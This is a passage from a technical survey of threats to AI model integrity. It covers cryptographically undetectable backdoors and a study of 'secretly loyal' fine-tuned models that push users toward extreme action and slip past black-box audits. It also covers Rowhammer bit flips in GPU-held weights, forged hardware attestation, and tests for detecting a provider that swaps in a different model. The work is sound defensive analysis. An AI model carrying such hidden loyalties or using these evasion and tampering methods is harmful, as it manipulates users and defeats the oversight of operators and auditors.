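The drawback is that 19 backdoored models now go undetected instead of ten. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two checks that both react to large weight changes would flag many of the same legitimate fine-tunes. Pairing a weight comparison with a behavioural test is more promising, because a legitimate fine-tune with unusual weights may still behave normally when someone adds a strange prefix.

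A pass is useful but limited evidence that a model is clean. In the example, the first test clears 97,912 models, ten of which are backdoored. A cleared model's risk of being backdoored is therefore about one in 9,800, down from one in 1,000. None of the scanners above has shown the 2% false-alarm rate that the example assumes. Showing with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is below 2% would require testing it on about 149 clean models with no false alarms.

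### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used cryptography to prove that some backdoors in classifiers can't be detected by any test in a reasonable time.

Their first construction adds a hidden signature check to a classifier. The attacker keeps a private signing key. The classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer if part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, and its usual answer otherwise. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers accept, and that the tester can send inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the classifier. Microsoft's scanner relies on triggers tolerating variations, which this trigger would not do.

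Someone who holds the weights might notice the part of the model that checks the signature. The second part of the work addresses this, but for much simpler networks, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only what comes after it is trained. The attacker draws those numbers from a specially designed distribution that looks random. Under stronger assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data cannot distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

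The proofs rule out a general guarantee of detection, but they do not show that today's poisoned language models are undetectable. The second construction does not cover transformers, which nearly all language models use, and an attacker who only poisons some training data does not control the random numbers. The backdoors that scanners have caught were planted by ordinary fine-tuning or editing, with no attempt to hide them cryptographically.

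### Secret loyalties

Planted behaviour that has no fixed phrase or response poses a different difficulty. Banerjee and Aarne had treated secret loyalties as a future possibility. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved normally.

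The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and at most 1% of the time when the conversation was about a different politician. The loyalty was much harder to plant than an ordinary backdoor. It took about 60,000 training examples, while a backdoor with a fixed phrase and response needed fewer than 1,000 to work every time.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through their answers alone, using techniques such as asking directly about hidden loyalties, writing the start of the model's answer and having it write both sides of a conversation. Auditors who knew only that a secret loyalty might exist found nothing, as did those who knew the condition that activated it. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique detected the loyalty in five of 30 answers. An automated auditing agent did no better without the name.

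These failures occurred partly because the behaviour rarely appeared during the audits. Even when the auditing agent knew both the politician and the condition, it drew out the behaviour in only 40–50% of runs. The 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs before fine-tuning, more than it did afterwards. An auditor therefore has to compare the suspect model with a normal one before drawing any conclusion.

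*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders can exploit a secretly loyal model's need to favour a particular person or organisation. They can ask the same question about different possible beneficiaries and look for special treatment. This worked to some extent for Lamerton and Roger when they had full knowledge of the loyalty. In their test, 18% of answers favoured the politician the model was loyal to, and 4–8% favoured each of four others. Without that knowledge, testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, 20 times each, would take 200,000 audit runs. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* considers a model that would use its own judgement to serve its beneficiary all the time, so there would be no trigger to search for.

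### What a defender can hold that an auditor cannot

In their audits, Lamerton and Roger used only the models' answers, which are all an outsider has. The signature construction also assumes a tester who cannot look inside the model. Many defenders have access to much more than a model's answers.

| Examiner | What they hold | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | The model's answers | Test its behaviour |
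| User of a downloaded model | The weights as well | Search for triggers and run probes |
| User of a fine-tune with a trusted base | A reference copy as well | Compare the weights |
| Developer | The training data, code and earlier checkpoints as well | Search the data, trace when a behaviour appeared and retrain |

Inspecting the training data can reveal planted behaviour that questioning the model does not. Lamerton and Roger had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100 from the training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, it gave its highest rating to seven conversations, five of which were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, it gave that rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned.

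This kind of monitoring is less reliable than Lamerton and Roger conclude. About 12 of the first 100 conversations were expected to be poisoned, so the highest rating caught fewer than half of them. At the lower share, two of the three alarms were false, and if that pattern held, reviewers of a million conversations would face about 20,000 false alarms. Still, one correctly flagged conversation reveals the beneficiary and the condition, which the outside auditors did not know. Data designed to look harmless, as in the Phantom Transfer attack, would defeat this check.

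Once the developer has a suspicious prompt, they can test it on earlier checkpoints to find when the behaviour appeared. Testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of the training run introduced the behaviour, and repeating this narrows 1,000 checkpoints to one in about ten tests. The developer can then examine the data and code used just before that checkpoint. A developer who controls the training can also choose its random numbers, which removes the opportunity the attacker relies on in the second cryptographic construction.

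Someone who downloads a finished model from an untrusted maker has none of these records, and the cryptographic proofs address that situation. The developer has them, but an insider who can rewrite the archived data and checkpoints can remove the evidence.

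## Protecting weights in memory from bit flips

A server may run a model from the same copy in memory for weeks, so the model can change after its files have passed every check. If a bit flips in that copy, meaning that a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0, the running model no longer matches the file on disk. Checking the file's hash won't detect the change, because the file itself hasn't changed.

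Faulty hardware or stray radiation sometimes causes bit flips. Researchers have also learned to cause them deliberately, using a program that has no permission to write to the memory it changes.

### How Rowhammer works

Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. The hardware has to open a whole row to read any cell in it. The charges leak, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second.

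Opening a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip. This is the Rowhammer attack, which Kim and colleagues demonstrated systematically in 2014. The attacking program reads only its own memory, so ordinary access controls do not stop it.

Memory manufacturers responded with target row refresh, which tracks rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker has room for only a few rows, so attackers fill it with decoys. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) tested this on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. The researchers got no flips from hammering 16 or fewer rows in a bank, but got them consistently with 17 or more. The weakest cells they found flipped after about 12,300 openings of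 a nearby row within one 23-millisecond refresh cycle.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Many models store each weight in 16-bit floating point (FP16), which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit s gives the sign, five bits give an exponent e, and ten bits give a fraction m. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has m = 0 and e = 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of e gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping any other bit changes this weight much less.

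| Format | Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Last bit of the fraction | About 0.5005 |
| FP16 | Sign | −0.5 |
| FP16 | Top bit of the exponent | 32,768 |
| BF16, which has an eight-bit exponent | Top bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer, scaled to cover −1 to 1 | Top bit | −0.5 |

A bit flip that makes one weight enormous can ruin every answer, because that weight swamps the other numbers in its layer and later layers use the result. An 8-bit integer stays within a fixed range whichever bit flips, so attackers usually need more flips against 8-bit models, according to *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026).

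### Eight flips on an RTX A6000

Lin and colleagues were the first to cause Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. Their A6000 had 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards, and its error correction was switched off. They hammered four of its 384 banks for 30 hours each and found eight flips, with at least one in each of the four. The same method caused none on a laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre card that uses HBM2e memory instead.

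They then attacked a model on a time-shared card, where two customers' programs take turns of about a quarter of a second and both keep their data in memory. The attacker finds a weak cell in their own memory and releases the block that contains it. The victim's program then requests memory, receives that block and stores weights in it. On later turns, the attacker hammers the rows next to the weak cell. This worked because both programs used a popular memory manager that reuses released blocks immediately.

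All five models attacked were image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3), not language models. Lin and colleagues tried four of the eight flips on each classifier, with FP16 weights. The two flips that hit the top exponent bit each cut every model's accuracy to 0.12% or less. ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.02%, which is worse than guessing at random among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit the fraction and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

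These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each with the weights in a different position in memory, but the attacker needed far fewer. With one of the harmful flips, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average after eight attempts. The damage was limited on models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips hit the top exponent bit.

### Bit flips in language models

Three studies of language models ask for different things from the attacker, and none gives solid evidence of flips in real memory.

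| Study | Flips | What the attacker must have | Flips in real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, October 2025 | 1 | An account on the machine and a map of the model's sensitive bits | Claimed, but unconfirmed |
| Almalky and colleagues, November 2025 | 1 to 24 | The model's architecture; test questions too, to steer its answers | None reported |
| Guo and colleagues, February 2026 | Fewer than 50 | The full weights and access to the same machine | Assumed to be possible |

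In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim that they logged in remotely to a machine running a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights and flipped one chosen bit in the machine's main memory in about 32 seconds. They report that the model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to zero.

Several details cast doubt on this. Yan and colleagues do not identify the memory module, and they report a success rate of 100% in one place and about 96–98% in another. They say the attacker needs no administrator rights, but two of their three ways to locate the bit in physical memory normally require those rights on Linux. The third is a rough estimate for a controlled set-up.

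The reported rate of 464 accesses a second is also far too low for Rowhammer, unless each "access" means a whole burst. At that rate, a row would be opened about 30 times in a 64-millisecond refresh cycle, but flipping a bit in this kind of memory typically takes thousands of openings. The most alarming output, that humans should be exterminated, was a response to a prompt asking the model to explain why they should be.

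It is more plausible that a single flip, once made, can severely damage a language model. Guo and colleagues cite a separate study, SBFA, in which one flip did this to Qwen3-14B, and PrisonBreak, in which fewer than 25 flips got round a model's safeguards.

*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to find such bits without seeing the victim's weights. The attacker studies a public model with the same architecture and picks the layer that most changes the spread of the model's internal numbers. The attacker then scores each weight in that layer by multiplying its size by the usual strength of its input, tries flipping the top bit of the highest-scoring weights, and keeps the flips that do the most damage.

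Almalky and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 13 billion weights, stored in 8-bit or 4-bit form. One bit flip was enough to ruin the 4-bit Llama-2-7B, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.8 to 665 and lowering its score on a four-option knowledge test from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing. It took 24 flips to ruin the 4-bit Mistral-7B.

The "steering" in this study was crude. An attacker with access to the test questions could make 8-bit models choose option C almost regardless of the question. Llama-2-7B chose C every time after two bit flips, and Llama-3-8B chose it about 90% of the time after ten.

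The claim that the attacker needs only the architecture also goes further than the evidence supports. The experiments showed that flipping the same bits damaged a model's performance on many tasks, but not that flipping bits chosen on one model would damage another that a company had trained separately.

TFL gives an attacker finer control but requires the victim's exact weights. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as William Henry Harrison for the first US president. Each round searches for one bit whose flip makes the false answer more likely, with a penalty for harm to unrelated answers. The search stops when the attack succeeds or after 50 rounds. Guo and colleagues report success on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models with little damage to other answers. The result resembles a backdoor planted by editing the file, but it would disappear when the server reloaded the weights.

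Flipping a particular bit is much harder than flipping any sensitive one. GPUHammer found about two weak cells in each bank of 1.07 billion bits. An attacker who only wants to damage the model can use any weight whose top exponent bit falls on one of them. TFL would need dozens of specific bits to each fall on a weak cell that flips in the right direction, and none of these studies shows how to arrange that on a graphics card.

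### From one flip to control of the machine

An attacker can avoid this problem by corrupting the card's page tables instead of the weights. A page table records where each block of a program's data sits in physical memory. The right bit flip can redirect an entry so that the attacker's program gains access to another page table. The program can then write its own entries there and reach all of the card's memory. The attacker could then copy the weights or edit them in any way, including making the backdoor edits described earlier.

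Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, used this method on the A6000 and then took over the host computer. TechSpot reports that successful attacks can read and write both the card's memory and the computer's main memory. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with it switched off, but GPUBreach took control even with it on.

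These attacks still produced few flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that earlier attacks opened the rows that cause flips about as rarely as the decoys, partly because the card merges repeated requests for the same row. They found a way to stop the merging, and also found that target row refresh seems to act only once in about 72 refresh intervals, which leaves long gaps for heavy hammering. Their pattern opened the rows that cause flips up to 110,000 times per refresh cycle, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer's.

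| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The claim of up to 23,500 times as many flips comes from comparing GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced about 2,600 times as many flips on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000. The extra flips cut the time to take control of an A6000 system, including the search for usable flips, from almost 22 hours to about one minute.

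All four GPUThor cards use GDDR6 and belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. The attack caused no flips on the cards with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 that Lin and colleagues tested. Most large language models run on data-centre cards with HBM, so these results do not show that those models are exposed. HBM may still be vulnerable, since the A6000 also looked fairly resistant until someone found a better attack pattern.

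### What error correction catches

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits that let the hardware find and repair bit flips. Lin and colleagues infer from their tests that the A6000 keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. Whether ECC can repair the data depends on how many bits flip within one such block.

| Flips in one block | What ECC does | Consequence |
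|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects it | The program carries on with the right data |
| Two | Detects them but cannot correct them | The card stops every program and needs a reset |
| Three | Can treat them as one flip and wrongly change a fourth bit | The program can carry on with wrong data and no alarm |

Error-correcting code (ECC) would have stopped the original GPUHammer attack, in which each flip was the only one in its row, but cloud providers often leave it off. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that ECC made machine-learning programs 3–10% slower, cut memory bandwidth by up to 12% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

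GPUThor causes so many flips that some land in the same block. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of the A6000 with ECC on and got 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. The detected errors alone are enough to attack availability. They occurred about once an hour, and a cloud machine takes roughly 20 minutes to recover, so a persistent attacker could keep it out of service for more than a fifth of the time.

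The undetected error let Lin and colleagues take full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. They could also exploit some of the detected errors, because the card lets programs keep running and using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after it finds an error. The final steps of the attack take less than 1 millisecond. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions. This second route worked only with the IOMMU off, and they assumed that the attacker already knew the location of a key structure in the computer's memory.

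The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gives full control of the host on all four cards with ECC on. The paper by Lin and colleagues supports this only for the A6000. They could not switch ECC on for the other three, which were rented cloud cards. They found two triple flips on the A5000 with ECC off, so that card is probably vulnerable with ECC on too, but they have not shown it.

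ECC is still worth its overhead on these cards. The whole attack on an A6000 takes about a minute without ECC. When ECC is on, the attacker first needs about four days of hammering to find a usable combination of flips, then up to two minutes for the attack itself. Single flips during the search also raise the card's count of corrected errors, which an administrator can monitor. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an alarm should trigger at the first sudden rise.

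### Keeping other people's programs off the card

Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the card, so the most direct defence is to give the model a card of its own. This prevents the attack in *GPUHammer*, which needs the attacker's and victim's data in the same memory bank, but it leaves capacity unused when the model is not busy. Two Nvidia features should also prevent the attack, though Lin and colleagues inferred this from the designs and left testing for later. Multi-Instance GPU, on cards that support it, gives each customer separate memory channels, and confidential computing mode assigns whole cards to one customer.

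A card with only one customer can still run hostile code. The page-table attacks also work from an ordinary program on an unshared machine, and a malicious model file could run such a program as it loads. Owners therefore need the precautions for untrusted files described earlier, and should run unfamiliar models on a separate machine.

The IOMMU is a useful second barrier. It stops GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's route through detected errors from reaching the host, but it does not stop GPUBreach or the route through an undetected error. It does not protect weights on the GPU, because it controls only the GPU's access to the computer's main memory. Ubuntu systems often have it off by default, so an owner has to check. None of the GPU studies measured its effect on speed.

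Software can also make it harder for an attacker to place the victim's data on a weak memory cell. Lin and colleagues suggest changing the layout of physical memory on each run and delaying the reuse of released blocks. Both could slow programs or waste memory, but these effects have not been measured.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

A server can periodically rehash the weights in memory and compare the result with the hash of the copy it first loaded. This would catch any change still present at the time of the check, including one that ECC missed. The server could then reload the verified file onto another card, since the same weak cell might flip again.

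Lin and colleagues mention checksums, short values computed from the data, as a possible defence but don't estimate their overhead. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 16 gigabytes, and an A6000 GPU can read at most 768 gigabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes at least 21 milliseconds. Computing a secure hash would take longer. Checking once a minute seems practical, but the model could give wrong answers for up to a minute before a check detected the change.

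Range checks are simpler. The owner records the largest weight in each matrix when the model loads, and the server raises an alarm if a weight later exceeds it. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 1, so the check would catch a jump to 32,768, but it would miss a flipped sign or a change in the fraction bits. It is nearly useless for 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which Almalky and colleagues attacked, because every value these formats can store is within range.

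Their study suggests a way to check weights with less computation. They found nearly the same sensitive weights in a given model when they used different public datasets. When they protected those weights in Mistral-7B and searched again, the attack needed more flips. A server could therefore check a short list of sensitive weights very often and the whole model less often. But this would not stop an attacker who switched to weights outside the list.

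These checks assume that the attacker can only flip bits. Someone who controls the machine can change the checking program or its reference hash. A separate machine could hold the hash, but it would still depend on the compromised one to report the weights accurately. Remote proof of which model a server loaded can't detect bits flipped after loading.

### No known attack outside a laboratory

None of these studies or press reports describes a Rowhammer attack on a real victim's model. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, a post on the security vendor Kaspersky's blog, calls the attack partially effective and such attacks largely theoretical. That fairly describes what criminals have done so far, but Lin and colleagues took control of a real card and computer in their laboratory. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, and The Next Web reports that the exploit code, which will make the attack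 easier to copy, is due for release on 15 November.

The lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it would be for stolen keys, whose use shows up on the owner's bill. A flipped weight leaves no altered file, and restarting the server erases the change. An owner who saw a model start producing nonsense would probably blame faulty memory and restart. Saving the card's error counts and a hash of the weights in memory before restarting would preserve some evidence.

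## Confirming which model a cloud service is running

A customer of a hosted model cannot hash its files or inspect its memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a provider might quietly run a different model from the one it advertises. A smaller model or a quantised copy costs less to serve, and a busy provider may send requests to whichever version has spare capacity. An intruder may also have replaced the model, as in the Larkfield example.

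There are three ways to check, and each requires trust in something different.

| Method | What the customer needs | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The hash that an honest machine would report | The chip makers, the published software and everyone who can touch the server |
| Commitments to the computation | The model's weights, in some schemes | The scheme's cryptography and set-up, and the random choice of what to check |
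| Statistical tests on answers | Answers from a trusted copy | That the provider treats test questions like any others |

All three compare the running model with a reference model. None of them shows that the reference is free of backdoors, just as a valid signature on a file doesn't show that the file is free of them.

### Evidence signed by the hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can hide a computation from the cloud provider and produce a signed attestation that it ran the customer's chosen code (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are versions for whole virtual machines, and Nvidia has one for its recent data-centre graphics cards.

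A typical exchange has six steps:

1. The provider publishes its model-serving software, which contains the hash of the promised weights. Anyone can then calculate the launch measurement, a hash of the machine's starting contents, that an honest machine should report.
2. When the protected machine starts, trusted firmware computes the actual launch measurement and stores it.
3. The software loads the weights and stops if their hash is wrong. The launch measurement covers the weights only through this check.
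4. The customer sends a random number and asks for a report.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the launch measurement, the random number and a public key created inside the protected machine. The graphics card signs its own report.
6. The customer checks the signatures, the firmware versions and the measurement, then uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report.

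The protection slows the model modestly. When Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100, it cut output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. They consider adoption the bigger obstacle, because providers have to publish enough of their software for anyone to know what the measurement should be.

The last step is also vulnerable. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert the connection so that the customer verifies a genuine server but sends encrypted data to a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

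### Forged reports

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal the key that makes its reports trustworthy. The researchers spent less than $1,000 building an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, and used it to record encrypted memory traffic. Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always looks the same when encrypted, and an observer can learn to recognise it.

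The researchers watched Intel's own attestation software produce a signature. Each signature uses a fresh secret number k, and the software looks up pieces of k in a table. By recognising the encrypted table entries, the researchers recovered k, which is enough to calculate the private key d from a single signature:

d = (sk − z)/r

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, z is the hash of the signed message, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. With d, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report about any software on any computer. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran a language-model application with no protection.

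*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, which makes genuine hardware sign a false measurement. A $159 interposer causes an error during a write to memory and suppresses the alert, so the memory discards the write without the processor detecting it. The old data still decrypts correctly because the encryption does not prove that data is current. On Intel TDX, the attacker uses dropped writes to corrupt the page tables of their own protected machine, then overwrites its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. The backdoored machine then gets a valid signed report. In an earlier attack on AMD servers with older DDR4 memory, researchers achieved a similar result by capturing the encrypted measurement of a genuine machine and replaying it while a malicious one started (Keysight, 2025).

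Intel and AMD do not plan to fix these attacks, because they do not claim to protect against physical tampering. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change" the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view and planned no firmware update, according to the forum post. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave a similar answer to DDRop, which a simple software patch would not stop. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

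The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's owner and fears only remote intruders. It is much less helpful to a customer worried about model substitution, because the suspect may own the servers. TEE.fail is especially useful to a dishonest provider because a key taken from one machine can sign reports for a whole fleet, whereas DDRop needs a board in every server that will produce forged measurements. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of TEEs now check that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only listed processors. A customer who wants attestation to reveal a cheating provider should therefore insist that someone other than the provider houses the hardware.

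Some attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud host changes how an AMD processor routes memory traffic during start-up. The processor's security firmware then reports that it has set up the protections when it has not, and the host can forge attestation reports. AMD treated this as an ordinary vulnerability and issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack on the same routing system that can forge valid reports. Customers should check the firmware version in each report, but that protects them only against flaws the maker has already fixed.

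### Committing to the computation

A check based on cryptographic commitments does not need special hardware. A commitment is a short value that fixes a set of data without revealing it. If a provider commits to a model's internal numbers before the customer chooses which ones to check, the provider cannot change them afterwards.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, build their commitments from polynomials. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 5. The polynomial f(X) = X² + 1 takes those values at X = 0, 1 and 2. The commitment is f(τ), where τ is a number that nobody is supposed to know, in a disguised form that still allows some arithmetic. When the customer asks for the value at X = 1, the provider answers 2 and proves that f(X) − 2 is divisible by X − 1:

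X² + 1 − 2 = (X − 1)(X + 1)

The proof is the disguised value of X + 1 at τ. If the provider claimed 3 instead, the left side would be X² − 2, which X − 1 does not divide, so the provider would have no valid proof.

In the full scheme, the data are the vectors that the model's layers produce while computing an answer. Baser and colleagues arrange these numbers in a multidimensional grid and use polynomials in several variables, which are faster to fit. The server combines the commitments into one short value and sends it with the answer. The customer then picks some layers and asks for particular numbers and the inputs that produced them. The customer checks these against the commitment, then recomputes the numbers from the inputs and the model's weights. This suits open-weight models, but the seller of a secret model would have to reveal some of its weights.

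To test the scheme against tampering, the researchers added noise to weights and internal vectors, changed prompts and answers, and ran cheaper versions of the model. The table shows their comparison on LLaMA2-13B, where an ordinary answer took 10.2 seconds. TOPLOC fingerprints the model's last layer and requires the customer to rerun the model. zkLLM proves every operation without revealing the weights.

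| Scheme | Extra time for the provider | Checking time | GPU memory for checking | Tampering detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 s | 3.95 s | None | 100% |
| TOPLOC | 0.141 s | 0.081 s | 71 GB | 82.59% |
| TensorCommitments | 0.099 s | 0.012 s | None | 96.02% |

TensorCommitments added work equal to 0.97% of the answer's computing time for the provider and 0.12% for the customer. Detection rates were between 94.9% and 96.3% on three newer models. When a provider secretly used 4-bit weights, TensorCommitments detected this 90% of the time, compared with 62% for TOPLOC. These comparisons somewhat favour TensorCommitments, because its designers wrote some of the attacks to leave TOPLOC's fingerprint unchanged.

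Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not prove that the whole answer is correct. It can miss tampering in a layer that the customer did not pick, and it ignores differences within a set tolerance, which might include an edit as small as Tanveer's to Phi-2. When the customer always checked the most influential layers, only 3.98% of attacks changed the output and escaped detection, but a provider who knew this could tamper with the other layers and never be caught. Choosing layers at random meant that any layer might be checked, but raised the figure to 10.62%. The scheme's one-time set-up also creates τ, and anyone who kept a copy of it could forge proofs, so several parties should run the set-up together.

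The alternative scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026) is better suited to secret models. The provider publishes a hash of its reference model and, with each answer, commits to the scores behind every choice of token. An auditor picks requests at random, and the provider must then prove cryptographically how those scores compare with the reference model's. Recording the scores takes only about 1 kilobyte per token, and the computationally demanding proof is needed only for the audited requests. The hash can show that a provider is still using the model it committed to, but because the weights are secret, customers cannot use it to confirm that this is the advertised model.

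*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (April 2026), a newer proposal, uses commitments to features extracted from the model's internal vectors. It detected every substitute tried on three models of up to 9 billion weights. It slowed the server by 18.5% when requests came one at a time and by at most 2.1% when they came in batches of 32.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

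A customer whose provider offers neither attestation nor commitments can still compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. One answer proves little, because models choose tokens partly at random, so the customer compares two collections of answers. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the first collection) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

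Cai and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the hosted model answers "yes" 90% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the hosted model with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. MMD² is then 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32. To judge whether a result could be chance, the customer pools the two collections of answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large.

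The number of queries needed depends on how much the models differ. If the hosted model said "yes" 52% of the time instead of 90%, MMD² would be 0.0008. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 17 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect the difference at 90%, but about 9,800 would be needed at 52%. Real answers are longer and carry more information, so tests on them need fewer answers, but quantised copies are still very hard to detect.

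Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but the classifiers could distinguish 8-bit copies from originals no better than by guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmarks also failed to separate the copies from the originals. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, and the original scored 78.2%.

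Honest providers can also fail these tests. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the models, with random sampling turned off, and the answers never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and serving software differed. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These are much more sensitive to changes in the weights, but they also vary with hardware and software, and a provider can stop supplying them.

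A dishonest provider can defeat any test that it recognises. For example, it can keep a list of benchmark questions, answer those with the real model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Asking the model its name is even less useful, since the provider can add a hidden instruction to claim another identity. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed to be harder to spot and to need fewer queries. It ranks the hosted model's answers against those of a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The safest questions resemble the customer's normal traffic and are sent at irregular times from an ordinary account.

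### How many checks are enough

A provider can also mix a few substitute answers in with genuine ones. Suppose 1% of answers come from a substitute and the customer can reliably check any single answer. Each randomly chosen check misses the substitution with probability 0.99, so the chance that 300 checks catch at least one substitute is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only 0.1% of answers were substitutes, the customer would need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. Missing some substitutes weakens the result only slightly. If 1% of answers were substitutes and the check caught 90% of them, the rate TensorCommitments achieved against 4-bit weights, 300 checks would still catch at least one about 93% of the time. False alarms do more harm, because a check that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine answers would raise about three alarms in 300 even if the provider were honest, as many as the substitutes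 expected at the 1% rate.

The calculation applies to checks on individual answers, such as commitments, but not to tests like MMD that use a whole collection of answers. If a share r of the answers comes from the substitute, MMD² falls to r² times its value for full substitution. At 20% substitution, it is 4% of that value, which helps explain why the MMD test by Cai and colleagues did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. At 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of that value, so a customer with 300 answers would have almost no chance of detecting the substitution.

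## How stolen credentials are used and resold

Someone with stolen credentials may run up charges on a customer's account even when the provider serves the model it promised. Companies have reported cases of this attack, known as LLMjacking, since 2024, whereas most of the evidence on tampering comes from experiments. It is harder to establish how common LLMjacking is and how much it costs a typical victim.

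### The first reports

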